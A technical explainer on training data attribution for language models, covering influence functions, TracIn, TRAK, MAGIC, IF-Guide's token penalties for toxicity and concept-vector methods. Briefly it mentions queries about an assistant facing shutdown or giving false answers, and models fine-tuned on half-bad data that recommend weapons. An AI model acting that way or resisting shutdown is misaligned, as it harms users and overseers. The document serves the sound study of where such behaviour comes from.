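Grosse and colleagues, at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, applied influence functions to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest models previously studied this way were image models with 300 million parameters. EK-FAC made the inverse curvature practical to approximate, but computing the gradients of every document in a corpus still takes as much work as pretraining, and a naive search would repeat that work for every query.

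For each query, they first ran a keyword search using a variant of BM25, kept the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences, and computed gradients only for those. Because the search matches words, it misses influential documents that share none with the output.

Their other solution was to share the work between queries. A document's gradient is the same for every query, so it only has to be computed once if all the query gradients fit in memory. They compressed each query gradient, layer by layer, into a matrix of rank 32, which changed the scores very little and let them hold hundreds of queries at once. They then scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens, about 5 billion tokens. They estimated that for most queries, they would need to scan about 5 million unfiltered sequences to match the keyword filter's ten best results, so the filter is about 500 times as efficient for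 the kind of influential text it can find.

The most influential text became more abstract as the models grew. These are some of the passages they showed:

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant refuses to trade harmlessness for helpfulness, warning of a "race to the bottom" | A comment about parody that contains the phrase "race to the bottom" | An article on designing goals for a learning agent so that it does no damage |
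| A word problem about selling clips | A court opinion about the clips that hold an elevator car | A worked explanation of how to average numbers of friends |
| A user asks for false answers, and the assistant names Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister and mentions the band Nickelback | A post about a Nickelback song | A satire of Brexit set on a Scottish island |

In the Bieber example, the 50 most influential sequences for the small model all contained keywords from the query. Those for the largest model included political satire, fake news and parodies of public figures. The researchers saw the same trend with other queries, including one about an assistant facing shutdown, and across languages. English sequences had almost no influence on Korean and Turkish translations of a query in the smallest model, but their influence grew with each larger model. The passages in the table are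 not always the top results, since the researchers skipped five sequences that mostly repeated stray tokens for the small model's word problem.

Simple facts were an exception. Even for the smallest model, the influential sequences often stated the answer.

A training sequence had much influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. Reversing the order reduced the influence almost to zero. A thread that opens with a threat and then turns into a quarrel should therefore do little to make the model answer a quarrel with a threat, even though it contains both.

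No single document accounted for an output. On the scale the researchers used, a score of 1 means one more copy of the sequence would multiply the probability of the whole completion by about 2.7. In the eight queries they plotted for the largest model, no sequence reached 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. The top 1% of sequences still accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence in the 22-billion-parameter model.

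Many of the completions came from a fine-tuned assistant larger than any of the four models, whereas the scores describe pretrained models. The scores therefore help explain how a model became able to produce such a reply, but not why the assistant produced it. The researchers also left out the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, and scored only the multilayer perceptrons, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested this simplification on a model with about 1.6 million such parameters. Leaving out attention lowered the accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52, a moderate loss that may differ in a model thousands of times larger.

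### TracIn, TRAK and methods that follow the training run

TracIn drops the curvature and looks at several checkpoints. At each one it multiplies the behaviour gradient by the document's gradient and by the step size, and it adds up the results:

TracIn score = −Σ ηₖ ∇f(θₖ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θₖ), summed over checkpoints k

This approximates how much the document's own training steps changed the behaviour. It ignores what later training did to those changes.

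TRAK compresses each gradient by random projection, which turns billions of numbers into a few thousand while roughly preserving dot products. It then treats the model as linear in its parameters, which makes the curvature matrix small enough to calculate. Developers can store the compressed gradients and reuse them for new queries. TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues used to trace facts, also stores compressed gradients.

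Trajectory-based methods follow the effect of a document through the rest of the training run. If plain gradient descent uses document z at step k with extra weight ε, the final parameters shift by approximately

Δ = −ε ηₖ × (I − ηH at the last step) × … × (I − ηH at step k + 1) × ∇L(z, θₖ)

Each bracket is the effect of one later training step. With a step size of 0.1, each later step keeps 90% of the shift in a direction with a curvature of 1, so 35% remains after 10 steps and almost nothing after 100. If the curvature is 0.01, about 90% remains after 100 steps. A document's effect therefore lasts longest in low-curvature directions, which later training does little to correct.

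This also explains the inverse curvature in the influence formula. If training uses the document at every step, with curvature h, its pushes add up to

η × [1 + (1 − ηh) + (1 − ηh)² + …] = 1/h

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses this connection to build SOURCE, a compromise between the two approaches. SOURCE divides training into a few segments, treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each, and approximates the curvature with EK-FAC.

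*MAGIC* (2025) differentiates through the entire training run without such approximations. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) defines the result, the metagradient, as the rate at which the behaviour changes with the weight of each training example. A developer can predict the effect of removing any group of examples by subtracting the entries for its members, so the same metagradient can be used for every group.

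Researchers compare these methods with the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. They retrain the model on many random subsets of the data, measure the behaviour each time, and compute the rank correlation between the measurements and the sums of the documents' scores. A value of 1 means that the method put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 is chance. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and used 400 retrained models for the comparison in the last column:

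| Method | Computation | Storage | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | One gradient per document and checkpoint | Several checkpoints | Not tested |
| TRAK | One gradient per document and model, usually for several models | Compressed gradients, reusable | Not tested |
| TrackStar | One gradient per document | Compressed gradients, reusable | 0.18 |
| EK-FAC | One gradient per document, plus the curvature | One checkpoint and the curvature factors | 0.26 |
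| SOURCE | EK-FAC's cost times the number of checkpoints, often 6 | Several checkpoints | 0.39 |
| MAGIC | The whole training run, forwards and backwards | About √N saved states for N steps | 0.98 |

Another version of MAGIC stores only about log N states but computes more. In their 2024 paper, Bae and colleagues found that TracIn and TRAK both scored below SOURCE on single-model tests, though TRAK improved a good deal when they combined several models. But *Traceprop* (2026) reports an LDS of only 0.03 for a combination of five TRAK checkpoints on a small image task, which took 691 seconds on a GPU. That paper promotes a competing tool, so its result may understate TRAK's performance.

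Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to full differentiation that the budget allows, mainly because of the gap between 0.26 and 0.98. However, MAGIC and SOURCE need checkpoints from the training run, so an outsider who has only a model's final weights can apply these methods to their own fine-tuning but not to the original pretraining.

The Bergson library includes MAGIC, SOURCE, TrackStar and EK-FAC. Kronfluence, an older library, covers EK-FAC, while LogIX works with compressed gradients. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *dattri-LLM* that their library runs on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competitor and handles models of 110 billion parameters on four processors. Much of the saving comes from storing a layer's gradient as the inputs and output gradients that produce it. For a 512-token text and a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this takes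 4.2 million numbers instead of 16.8 million, with no loss of information. Attribution is therefore possible for quite large models, but no one is likely to retrain a model of that size hundreds of times to check the scores.

### Do the scores predict retraining?

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence scores with the effect of retraining without single examples. For a very small network classifying flowers, the rank correlation was 0.97. It fell to 0.51 without weight decay, a common training penalty that keeps parameters small. The correlation was lower for wider and deeper networks. On images of handwritten digits, it was 0.87 for a network of 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50, which has about 25 million. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, it was below 0.15.

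The comparison itself was part of the problem. When Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet model for two more passes over the data without removing any, the loss on one test image changed by 0.68. The effect of removing a single photograph out of 1.2 million is unlikely to stand out against changes of that size. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, also questioned the procedures researchers use to validate the scores.

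Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offered a more fundamental reply. They separated the mismatch into five parts:

- retraining starts from fresh parameters, while the formula starts from the finished model;
- damping keeps the parameters close to where they were;
- the finished model has usually not reached the minimum, so retraining also includes the effect of further training;
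- the formula replaces a curve with a straight line;
- the inverse curvature is approximate.

The first three accounted for most of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues argue that these three are differences in what is being estimated, not errors in the estimate. Influence functions estimate how the finished model would change if it unlearned one example while keeping its other predictions, and its parameters, close to what they were. Bae and colleagues call this the proximal Bregman response function. For a simple digit classifier, influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.01 with retraining from scratch, 0.35 with retraining from the finished model, and 0.99 with this function. For the larger ResNet-20, the figures were −0.06, 0.09 and 0.76.

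This is a good defence of the mathematics, but a developer who asks whether the model would threaten people if it had never read a certain thread is asking about retraining. Like the one-step test of Chang and colleagues, the function describes only a small adjustment to the finished model, so it can't capture how an early document changed the way the model organised its knowledge. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they tested EK-FAC against this function rather than against retraining. The test supports their approximation of the curvature, but it isn't evidence that removing the satire from the corpus would have changed the Bieber answer.

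### Groups of documents

A developer would normally remove many documents at once, and most methods predict the result by adding up the documents' scores. The total can be wrong even when the calculation for each document is nearly exact. In the example of the four numbers, the formula predicts a shift of +0.25 for removing 3 and −1.5 for removing 10, which add up to −1.25. Removing both leaves 1 and 2, whose mean is 1.5, so the true shift is −2.5, twice the prediction.

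Adding up the scores of many similar documents, such as the forty thousand fence quarrels, is also likely to underestimate the effect of removing them all. The finished model already predicts such threads well, so each has a small gradient and a low score.

Bae and colleagues found that the error of the straight-line approximation rose sharply as they removed more of the data. Single documents are also hard to evaluate. In the 2024 tests of SOURCE, every method agreed less with retraining when only one example was removed, presumably because its effect was smaller than the random variation between runs. Removing a group of documents has an effect large enough to measure, and the scores can still help choose the group. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on text about biology and other hazardous subjects, then repeated the fine-tuning without the 10% of tokens that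 MAGIC scored highest. The loss on biosecurity questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when tokens were removed at random. This result supports MAGIC's ranking of the tokens, but not the exact size of the effect it predicted.

### Influence through several stages of training

The influence formula assumes that the final parameters minimise the loss on all the training data together. This assumption fails for an assistant, because post-training moves its parameters away from the minimum for web text. The formula also does not account for the order of the documents in training.

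SOURCE can treat each training stage as a separate segment and carry the effect of an early document through the later ones. Bae and colleagues tested it on small image models that trained first on one set of images and then on another, such as digits rotated by different angles. In estimating how first-stage images affected the final model, SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than TRAK and ordinary influence functions did. The 2025 multi-stage method, which uses EK-FAC, also traces a fine-tuned model's outputs to pretraining data. Neither result shows that the approach works for a large assistant after reinforcement learning.

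A developer who scores only the last stage of training could miss the effect of earlier stages. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) trained one small model on code and another on web text, then gave both the same amount of arithmetic training. The model trained on code solved 130 of 200 test problems, and the one trained on web text solved 26. Scores for the arithmetic stage predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly in both models, with an LDS above 0.99, but they covered only arithmetic documents, so they could not attribute any of the difference to the code. Similarly, a fine-tuning file might produce threats in one model and not in another because the two were pretrained on different documents.

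### How reliable trajectory methods are in 2026

Following the training run solves some of these problems but introduces others. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that the largest avoidable error comes from assuming the wrong optimiser. Earlier formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers mostly use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. A document therefore affects later steps through those averages as well as through the parameters.

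When Deng and colleagues included the averages in the calculation, the rank correlation between estimated and true effects rose from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 at a low learning rate (the step size η). For Llama 3.2-1B, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate they tried, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. Large steps make the straight-line approximation less accurate, and the errors accumulate over later steps. They measured a document's true effect by leaving it out of one step and repeating the rest of the run exactly. This is a narrower test than ordinary retraining because it excludes the variation between independent runs.

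Lee and colleagues tested MAGIC on models with 86 million and 152 million parameters that learned arithmetic from scratch. Half of the training text came from the web, and the other half was synthetic arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, single facts such as "88 × 2 = 176", verbal procedures and code. Over the full run of the smaller model, 45% of the scores were not usable numbers. The derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step. At 0.45% a step, it would grow by a factor of more than 10⁵⁹ over 30,518 steps, while a standard 32-bit number can only reach about 10³⁸. Capping the growth produced usable numbers, but the scores were still not useful, with an LDS of 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs.

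The method worked well over short stretches of training. The LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 for four 100-step windows in the larger model. It was −0.08 for a 400-step window in the smaller model, but the batches (the texts the model trains on at each step) were also smaller, so length may not be the only cause. MAGIC's near-perfect score of 0.98 in the GPT-2 comparison came from a fine-tuning run, and these results suggest that it does not carry over to a full pretraining run.

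Even the accurate scores applied to only one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new ranking of the same blocks of text was almost uncorrelated with the old one (rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.09). The formats of the highest- and lowest-scoring blocks were much more consistent. Across runs, worked examples and single facts were more than twice as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the training data, and equally over-represented among the most harmful 5%, so their average score was close to zero.

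Deleting the worked examples had a large effect, even though that average would suggest they hardly mattered. When the researchers deleted them all and continued training from the point where the skill was just appearing, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random deletion. It solved 126 after they deleted the single facts and 139 after they deleted the code. Part of the worked examples' effect may come from their format, which matched the test.

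If threats behave like arithmetic, which nobody has shown, a list of the hundred most influential quarrels would describe only one training run and might be useless for filtering the data for the next. A developer would do better to group the scored documents by kind and count how often each kind appears at the top and bottom of the ranking. Removing all documents of one kind and retraining would then show whether that kind raises or lowers the rate of threats.

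## Tracing toxic continuations to single tokens of web text

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tested whether influence functions can find the pretraining text behind a model's toxic continuations. They changed the text they found and retrained the models from scratch, so few published tests are as direct. Deleting the most influential documents hardly reduced toxicity. Their second method, which they call IF-Guide, scores single tokens and penalises the model for predicting the worst-scoring ones. It reduced toxicity by about four fifths.

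### Deleting the most influential documents

Coalson and colleagues trained Pythia-160M on one billion tokens of OpenWebText for four epochs. The model's own continuations were toxic too rarely, and in too few ways, to serve as queries. They instead used sentences from RealToxicityPrompts whose original second half the Detoxify classifier rated as toxic.

The queries are therefore sentences that people wrote. The scores estimate which documents help the model predict such sentences. These may not be the same documents that make it generate toxic text.

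For K queries with prompts pₖ and continuations cₖ, the behaviour gradient is an average:

g(toxic) = (1/K) × Σ ∇log P(cₖ | pₖ), summed over the toxic queries

The score of a document x is −g(toxic)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x), with EK-FAC approximating the curvature H.

Removing up to 10% of the training text, starting with the highest-scoring text, lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33%, but raised perplexity by 21% and reduced accuracy on LAMBADA by 13%. A much simpler filter did better. It used Detoxify to flag toxic text, replaced that text with clean text, and cut the same model's expected maximum toxicity by 39% without raising perplexity.

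The experiment did not include a run with a random half of the text removed, so perplexity may have risen only because the model trained on half as much text. That does not as easily explain the small effect on toxicity. Coalson and colleagues found that the high-scoring documents were full of common tokens such as commas and "the". A model that predicts an insult also has to predict the ordinary English around it, so text that improves its English in general gets a high score.

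### Finding the tokens that matter

The first repair subtracts whatever toxic and ordinary sentences have in common. Coalson and colleagues computed a second average gradient, g(ordinary), from non-toxic queries and used the difference:

score of x = −(g(toxic) − g(ordinary))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

Suppose a model has two parameters, one for commas and one for insults, both with a curvature of 1. The average gradient is (5, 2) for toxic queries and (5, 0.1) for ordinary ones. Training on a financial report pushes the parameters by (3, 0), and training on a short insult pushes them by (0, 4). With the toxic queries alone, the report scores 15 and the insult 8. Subtracting the ordinary average from the toxic one leaves (0, 1.9), so the report scores 0 and the insult 7.6.

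The main experiments used about 20,000 toxic and 64,000 ordinary queries. The method worked noticeably less well with 1,000 queries in total, but nearly as well with 10,000 as with the full set.

The second repair scores tokens instead of documents. The loss on a document is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so the score splits up in the same way:

score of token j = −(g(toxic) − g(ordinary))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(xⱼ), where L(xⱼ) = −log P(xⱼ | all earlier tokens)

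If a page of 2,000 tokens contains five insulting ones that score 3 each, and the rest average −0.01, the page as a whole scores about −5. It would look as if it made the model politer. Token scores reveal the five. They also depend on context, so "pig" can score high in a quarrel and low in a farming manual. (An earlier version of the paper by Coalson and colleagues prints these formulas without the minus sign, which would put the tokens in reverse order.)

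Simply taking the highest-scoring tokens did not work well. Isolated high scores are often false alarms, so the third repair looks for clusters:

1. Mark every token whose score is in the top 1% of the corpus.
2. For each document, count the marked tokens and add up their scores. Rescale both figures to run from 0 to 1 across the corpus.
3. Rank the documents by the harmonic mean of the two figures, 2ab / (a + b), which is high only if both are high.
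4. Work down the ranking and select each marked token along with one token on either side. Stop at 20 million tokens, 2% of the corpus.

On their conference slides, Coalson and colleagues illustrate the method's aim with a sentence in which a man calls some women a series of obscene names, "according to official documents". The method should pick out only the obscene names. A document filter, by contrast, has to keep or discard the whole page, even if the page is a court report that merely quotes the abuse.

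### Penalising the tokens

IF-Guide leaves the selected tokens in the training text and reverses the sign of their loss. If T is the set of selected tokens in a document, the new loss is

L = −Σ log P(xⱼ | earlier tokens) for j outside T + λ × Σ log P(xⱼ | earlier tokens) for j in T

With λ = 0, the model gets no training signal from the selected tokens. With λ = 1, the value Coalson and colleagues chose, training lowers the probability of each selected token with the same weight it uses to raise the probability of the other tokens.

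This penalty is powerful but hard to control. The ordinary loss, −log p, raises a token's logit, the raw number from which the model computes the token's probability p. Its gradient on the logit has size 1 − p, which shrinks as the model learns the token. The penalty's gradient has the same size but lowers the logit, so it grows as the token becomes less likely and never fades. With λ above 1, training became unstable. The models repeated tokens endlessly, and their toxicity scores rose above 0.80.

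*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) used a gentler penalty, −log(1 − p), whose gradient with respect to the token's logit is p. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the gradient is 0.01, compared with 0.99 in IF-Guide, so this penalty has almost no effect on tokens that are already improbable.

IF-Guide is also sensitive to its other settings. The expected maximum toxicity of Pythia-410M was 0.135 with one neighbouring token on each side, 0.44 with none and 0.48 with two. Coalson and colleagues suspect that the wider window includes too much harmless text. It would also use up the 2% limit sooner, leaving room for fewer of the marked tokens. The researchers compared these settings using RealToxicityPrompts scores, which may make the result for Pythia-410M look better than it is, although the same settings worked on the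 other models.

### How much toxicity fell, and what it cost

The table gives expected maximum toxicity and perplexity on held-out web text. Lower is better for both. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a post-training method that teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers.

| Method | Pythia-160M: toxicity | Pythia-160M: perplexity | Llama-3.2-1B: toxicity | Llama-3.2-1B: perplexity |
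|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.557 | 25.8 | 0.584 | 17.8 |
| Word filter | 0.413 | 25.6 | 0.440 | 17.8 |
| Classifier filter | 0.339 | 25.6 | 0.371 | 17.7 |
| DPO | 0.348 | 26.5 | 0.481 | 18.0 |
| IF-Guide | 0.101 | 26.8 | 0.127 | 23.0 |

Without any defence, Pythia-160M produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 56% of prompts. With IF-Guide, that share fell to 5.4%. For Llama-3.2-1B, it fell from 59% to 8.5%.

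Reward-augmented decoding, which uses a second model to steer the first model's choice of each token, came closest to IF-Guide. It lowered toxicity to 0.118 and 0.162 on the two models and did better than IF-Guide after non-toxic prompts, but it slows down every reply. Combining the two methods lowered toxicity to 0.031 and 0.042.

Perplexity rose by 4% for Pythia-160M and by 29% for Llama-3.2-1B. The treated Llama model predicted web text worse than an untreated Pythia-410M (perplexity 20.8), which has less than half as many parameters and trained on the same text. The perplexity test included only text that Detoxify rated as non-toxic, so assigning lower probability to insults can't explain this. Coalson and colleagues attribute the larger increase in larger models to the small corpus, about a twentieth of the ideal size, and expect the increase to shrink with more data. That is plausible,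 but they didn't train any models from scratch on a larger corpus.

The treated model's continuations can be quite natural. Given a sentence about opponents who will "try to kill us on Turn 3", the original Pythia-2.8B generated a suggestion that everyone kill each other, while the treated model generated a suggestion to "outplay them and put them on tilt". Other continuations are fluent but go off topic.

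Coalson and colleagues used Detoxify to select the queries, run the classifier filter and score the results, so a check with a different classifier is useful. They scored the same continuations with one that detects implicit toxicity, such as stereotypes in polite language. For Pythia-1B, IF-Guide reduced the score from 0.548 to 0.245, while the classifier filter reduced it to 0.404 and DPO to 0.401. IF-Guide was still the best of these methods, but it cut toxicity by a factor of 2.2 on this measure, compared with a factor of 5 on Detoxify's. Implicit toxicity may be harder to remove, or some of the larger gain may be specific to Detoxify.

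### Scoring with a smaller model

Scoring a billion tokens with Llama-3.2-1B takes 145 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. Larger batches and less precise arithmetic make this about 2.5 times as fast. Coalson and colleagues saved more time by scoring the text with a small proxy model and then using the selected tokens to train a larger one. Scoring took 7.5 hours with Pythia-160M as the proxy.

The results were nearly as good as those each trained model achieved with its own scores. Across all pairs of proxy and trained model, expected maximum toxicity differed by at most 0.044 and perplexity by at most 2.7. Larger proxies were not consistently better.

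Yet two proxies agreed, on average, on only 45% of the tokens they selected. This is far above the 2% expected by chance, but it means that more than half of each list was replaceable. A token's presence on the list is therefore weak evidence that that particular token mattered. Similarly, in the arithmetic experiments of Lee and colleagues, the same kinds of text were influential across training runs, but the individual passages varied.

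### Separating the choice of text from the penalty

The main comparison changes two things at once. The filters choose text with a word list or a classifier and replace it, while IF-Guide chooses tokens by influence and penalises them. An appendix to the paper partly separates these, using Pythia-410M:

| How the text was chosen | What training did with it | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
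| No text chosen | Ordinary training | 0.571 | 20.8 |
| Detoxify, whole sequences | Replaced it | 0.356 | 20.6 |
| Detoxify, whole sequences | Penalised it | 0.272 | 88.4 |
| Plain influence, tokens | Penalised it | 0.445 | 21.0 |
| IF-Guide, tokens | Ignored it | 0.301 | 20.8 |
| IF-Guide, tokens | Penalised it | 0.135 | 21.9 |

IF-Guide's advantage over the classifier filter is 0.356 − 0.135 = 0.221. Ignoring the tokens IF-Guide chose gives 0.055 of this, and penalising them gives the other 0.166, so about three quarters of the advantage comes from the penalty and one quarter from the better choice of text. Each figure comes from a single training run, so even the sign of the 0.055 is uncertain.

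The choice of tokens matters much more with a penalty. Penalising the tokens with the highest plain influence scores left toxicity at 0.445, over three times the level IF-Guide reached. The subtraction and the search for clusters clearly improve on plain influence functions.

It is less clear whether they improve on a good classifier. When Coalson and colleagues penalised the text that Detoxify flagged, perplexity rose to 88, which made the model effectively unusable. But this test penalised whole training sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, most of them harmless, while IF-Guide penalised small groups of tokens.

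Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that penalising text chosen by a classifier can work if the classifier chooses smaller pieces. They continued training OLMo 1B on a mix that included toxic Reddit threads. A classifier scored each sentence, and training penalised only those it scored as almost certainly toxic. Perplexity on non-toxic Reddit text was 17.9, compared with 17.2 for a model trained only on the non-toxic sentences. The toxicity results are not comparable with those of IF-Guide, because the corpus, model and penalty all differ. A direct comparison, which is still missing, would use a classifier to choose 2% of the tokens in IF-Guide's corpus and apply IF-Guide's penalty to them.

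Experiments on removing medical knowledge are also relevant to the choice between working with tokens and working with documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering tokens removed as much of the unwanted ability as filtering documents, with less damage to other abilities. This advantage may not hold for every method. In *DETER* (2026), which suppresses medical knowledge during pretraining, acting only on medical tokens spared more knowledge of biology but made the medical knowledge easier to restore by fine-tuning. Noise in the token labels may partly explain why it was easier to restore.

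### Whether the chosen text caused the toxicity

The training run that ignored the tokens IF-Guide identified is the best evidence about what causes toxicity, because it removes a training signal without adding a new one. Toxicity fell by 47% when the model did not learn from those tokens, which made up 2% of the corpus. In their slides, Coalson and colleagues call filtering the identified tokens "ineffective", which understates this result.

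There was no comparison run that ignored a random 2% of tokens, but it is hard to see how doing that could nearly halve toxicity, so the tokens ignored in the actual run probably did contribute as a group. The paper describes this run both as ignoring the tokens and as filtering them out before training, so it is unclear whether the model still read them as context for later tokens.

This result doesn't validate the scores of single tokens or documents. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled evaluation of influence functions, found that their faithfulness is limited and warns that they may misidentify the data responsible for a behaviour. Coalson and colleagues also don't report how many of the chosen tokens Detoxify would have flagged anyway. Without that number, we can't tell whether the method mainly found text that is itself toxic, such as plain insults, or also found many tokens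 that a classifier would miss.

The penalised runs are weaker evidence about causes, because a penalty can also suppress behaviour that a model learned from other data. Coalson and colleagues fine-tuned six models, penalising tokens from OpenWebText. Four had been pretrained on the OpenWebText sample, while EleutherAI had pretrained the other two, Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-12B, on another corpus, the Pile. Toxicity fell further in the two Pythia models, even though most of what they had learned about insults must have come from the Pile, which probably shares some pages with OpenWebText. The penalty is still useful to a developer who only wants a politer model. Fluency suffered little, with perplexity rising by at most 6.5%, and about 400 million tokens of extra training produced most of the effect.

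Another experiment suggests that the penalty teaches models to suppress toxic text. Coalson and colleagues averaged Pythia-1B's internal activations after toxic prompts and after non-toxic ones, and took the difference as a "toxicity direction". Adding this direction to the treated model's activations had no effect, but subtracting it raised toxicity to 1.0. The untreated model never went above 0.69 in the same test. This result fits poorly with the paper's statement that its models "inherently lack such toxic directions". But the subtraction may just have broken the model, since the models that repeated tokens endlessly also had high toxicity scores.

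The treated models may also be slightly worse at recognising toxic text. After both versions of Pythia-2.8B received the same assistant training, the original correctly labelled 87.5% of toxic sentences and 27% of non-toxic ones, while the treated version correctly labelled 76.7% and 34%. Averaged over the two kinds of sentence, both models were right less than 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%, so the test is too weak to show whether the treatment made recognition worse.

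### Other corpora and larger models

Coalson and colleagues used the same billion tokens for both models when they passed a selection from one to the other. Because the selection is a list of positions in that text, it can't be applied to a different corpus. A developer with new documents has to score them too, but can still use the old scores.

The queries, test prompts and training text also come from OpenWebText. The test prompts were different from the queries, but the penalised text may have included some of the pages they came from. Expected maximum toxicity fell less in two tests with prompts from elsewhere. It fell by a factor of 2.2 to 4.2 on adversarial questions and prompts about demographic groups, compared with 4.2 to 5.5 on RealToxicityPrompts.

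Coalson and colleagues consider the method impractical for the largest commercial models, but it would take much less compute if a small proxy such as Pythia-160M is good enough. At 7.5 hours per billion tokens, scoring the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus would take about 44,000 processor-hours, roughly 3% of what it took to train the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. However, that model is 200 times the size of Pythia-160M. The largest gap they tested was a factor of 12, when they used Pythia-1B to choose the tokens for fine-tuning Pythia-12B.

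## Tracing behaviour through the model's internal activations

An influence function needs sample outputs as its query, and the documents it ranks highest often share the samples' wording. Most of the tokens in the threat "I know what time you leave for work" would also suit a message about sharing a lift, so a page of commuting advice that helps the model predict "leave for work" could outscore a thread full of differently worded threats. IF-Guide addressed this by subtracting the gradient of ordinary sentences. Another solution is to replace the sentence's probability with a measure of the harmful trait in the model's internal activations.

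In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) give an example of this problem from a model they fine-tuned on extreme opinions. When asked about revenge, the model recommended a black-market weapon and added remarks about identity verification and privacy. The researchers sorted the training examples by theme and added up each theme's influence on this answer. With ordinary influence functions, the top themes included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. When they instead measured influence on a direction for malice, the top themes included historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality.

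### Building a concept vector

At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. These are its activations. A concept vector is a direction in this space that stands for a trait, and the usual way to build one is to compare two groups of replies:

1. Collect a set of prompts, each with one reply that shows the trait and one that doesn't.
2. Run the model on both replies and average the activations at a chosen layer over each reply's tokens.
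3. Average the results within each group, and subtract.

v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

If both groups answer the same questions about car repair, the topic contributes equally to the two averages and cancels. Any consistent difference between the groups remains, whether or not it is the trait the researcher had in mind.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated these steps in *Persona vectors*. Their method needs only a plain-language description of the trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Researchers can test a vector by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. If the vector represents malice, the replies should become more malicious.

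### From the influence formula to a dot product

Kowal and colleagues put the concept vector into the influence formula. The behaviour becomes f(x) = v · a(x), where a(x) is the activation for a test text x, and the score of a training example z is

score(z) = −∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This method, called Concept Influence, still needs a test text, but it counts only the part of the activation that lies along v. The researchers used the fine-tuned model's most malicious replies as the test text.

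The chain rule separates the activations from the parameters. Let J(x) be the table of derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters, and let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations for z. Then ∇f(x) = J(x)ᵀv and ∇L(z) = J(z)ᵀg, so

score(z) = −vᵀ J(x) H⁻¹ J(z)ᵀ g

Four simplifications reduce this to a dot product:

1. Replace H⁻¹ with the identity matrix, which leaves −vᵀ J(x) J(z)ᵀ g. The score no longer accounts for how firmly the other training examples hold each parameter in place.
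2. Replace J(x) J(z)ᵀ with the identity as well, which leaves −v · g. The test text disappears from the formula. This assumes that a push on the activations for the training example carries over unchanged to the model's later replies.
3. Replace −g with the difference between two activations, one for the training reply r and one for the reply r′ that the model itself writes to the same prompt. The result, v · [a(r) − a(r′)], is the projection difference of Chen and colleagues, and it involves no gradients.
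4. Leave out the model's own reply. What remains is v · a(r), which Kowal and colleagues call the vector filter.

(The paper prints the gradient formulas without the minus sign, although the third step needs it.)

The third step is plausible but not proven. At the model's output, the negative gradient of the loss is exactly the token in the training text minus the probabilities the model gave, so it compares the training text with what the model would have written. At a middle layer, the gradient is only assumed to make this comparison. There is also no bound on the error from replacing the matrices with the identity. The derivation gives a reason the simpler scores might work, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

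The fourth step omits the comparison with the model's existing behaviour. Suppose one prompt asks for a villain's speech, and the training reply and the model's own reply both have a projection of 6 on the malice direction. For another prompt, the training reply tells a diabetic to skip insulin and has a projection of 3, while the model's own reply has 0.5. The projection difference is 0 for the speech and 2.5 for the medical reply, so the medical reply ranks first. The vector filter compares 6 with 3 and ranks the speech first, although training on it would add little to the malice the model already shows.

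### Four half-bad datasets and one real one

To test the scores, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was good replies, and the other half was extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. They ranked the examples with each method, removed those at the top or bottom, fine-tuned again, and had a language model rate how evil the new model's replies were from 0 to 100.

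| Method | Score | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | −∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z), with f from the probability of a reply | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | The same, with f = v · a(x) | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | v · [a(r) − a(r′)] | 142 |
| Vector filter | v · a(r) | 57 |

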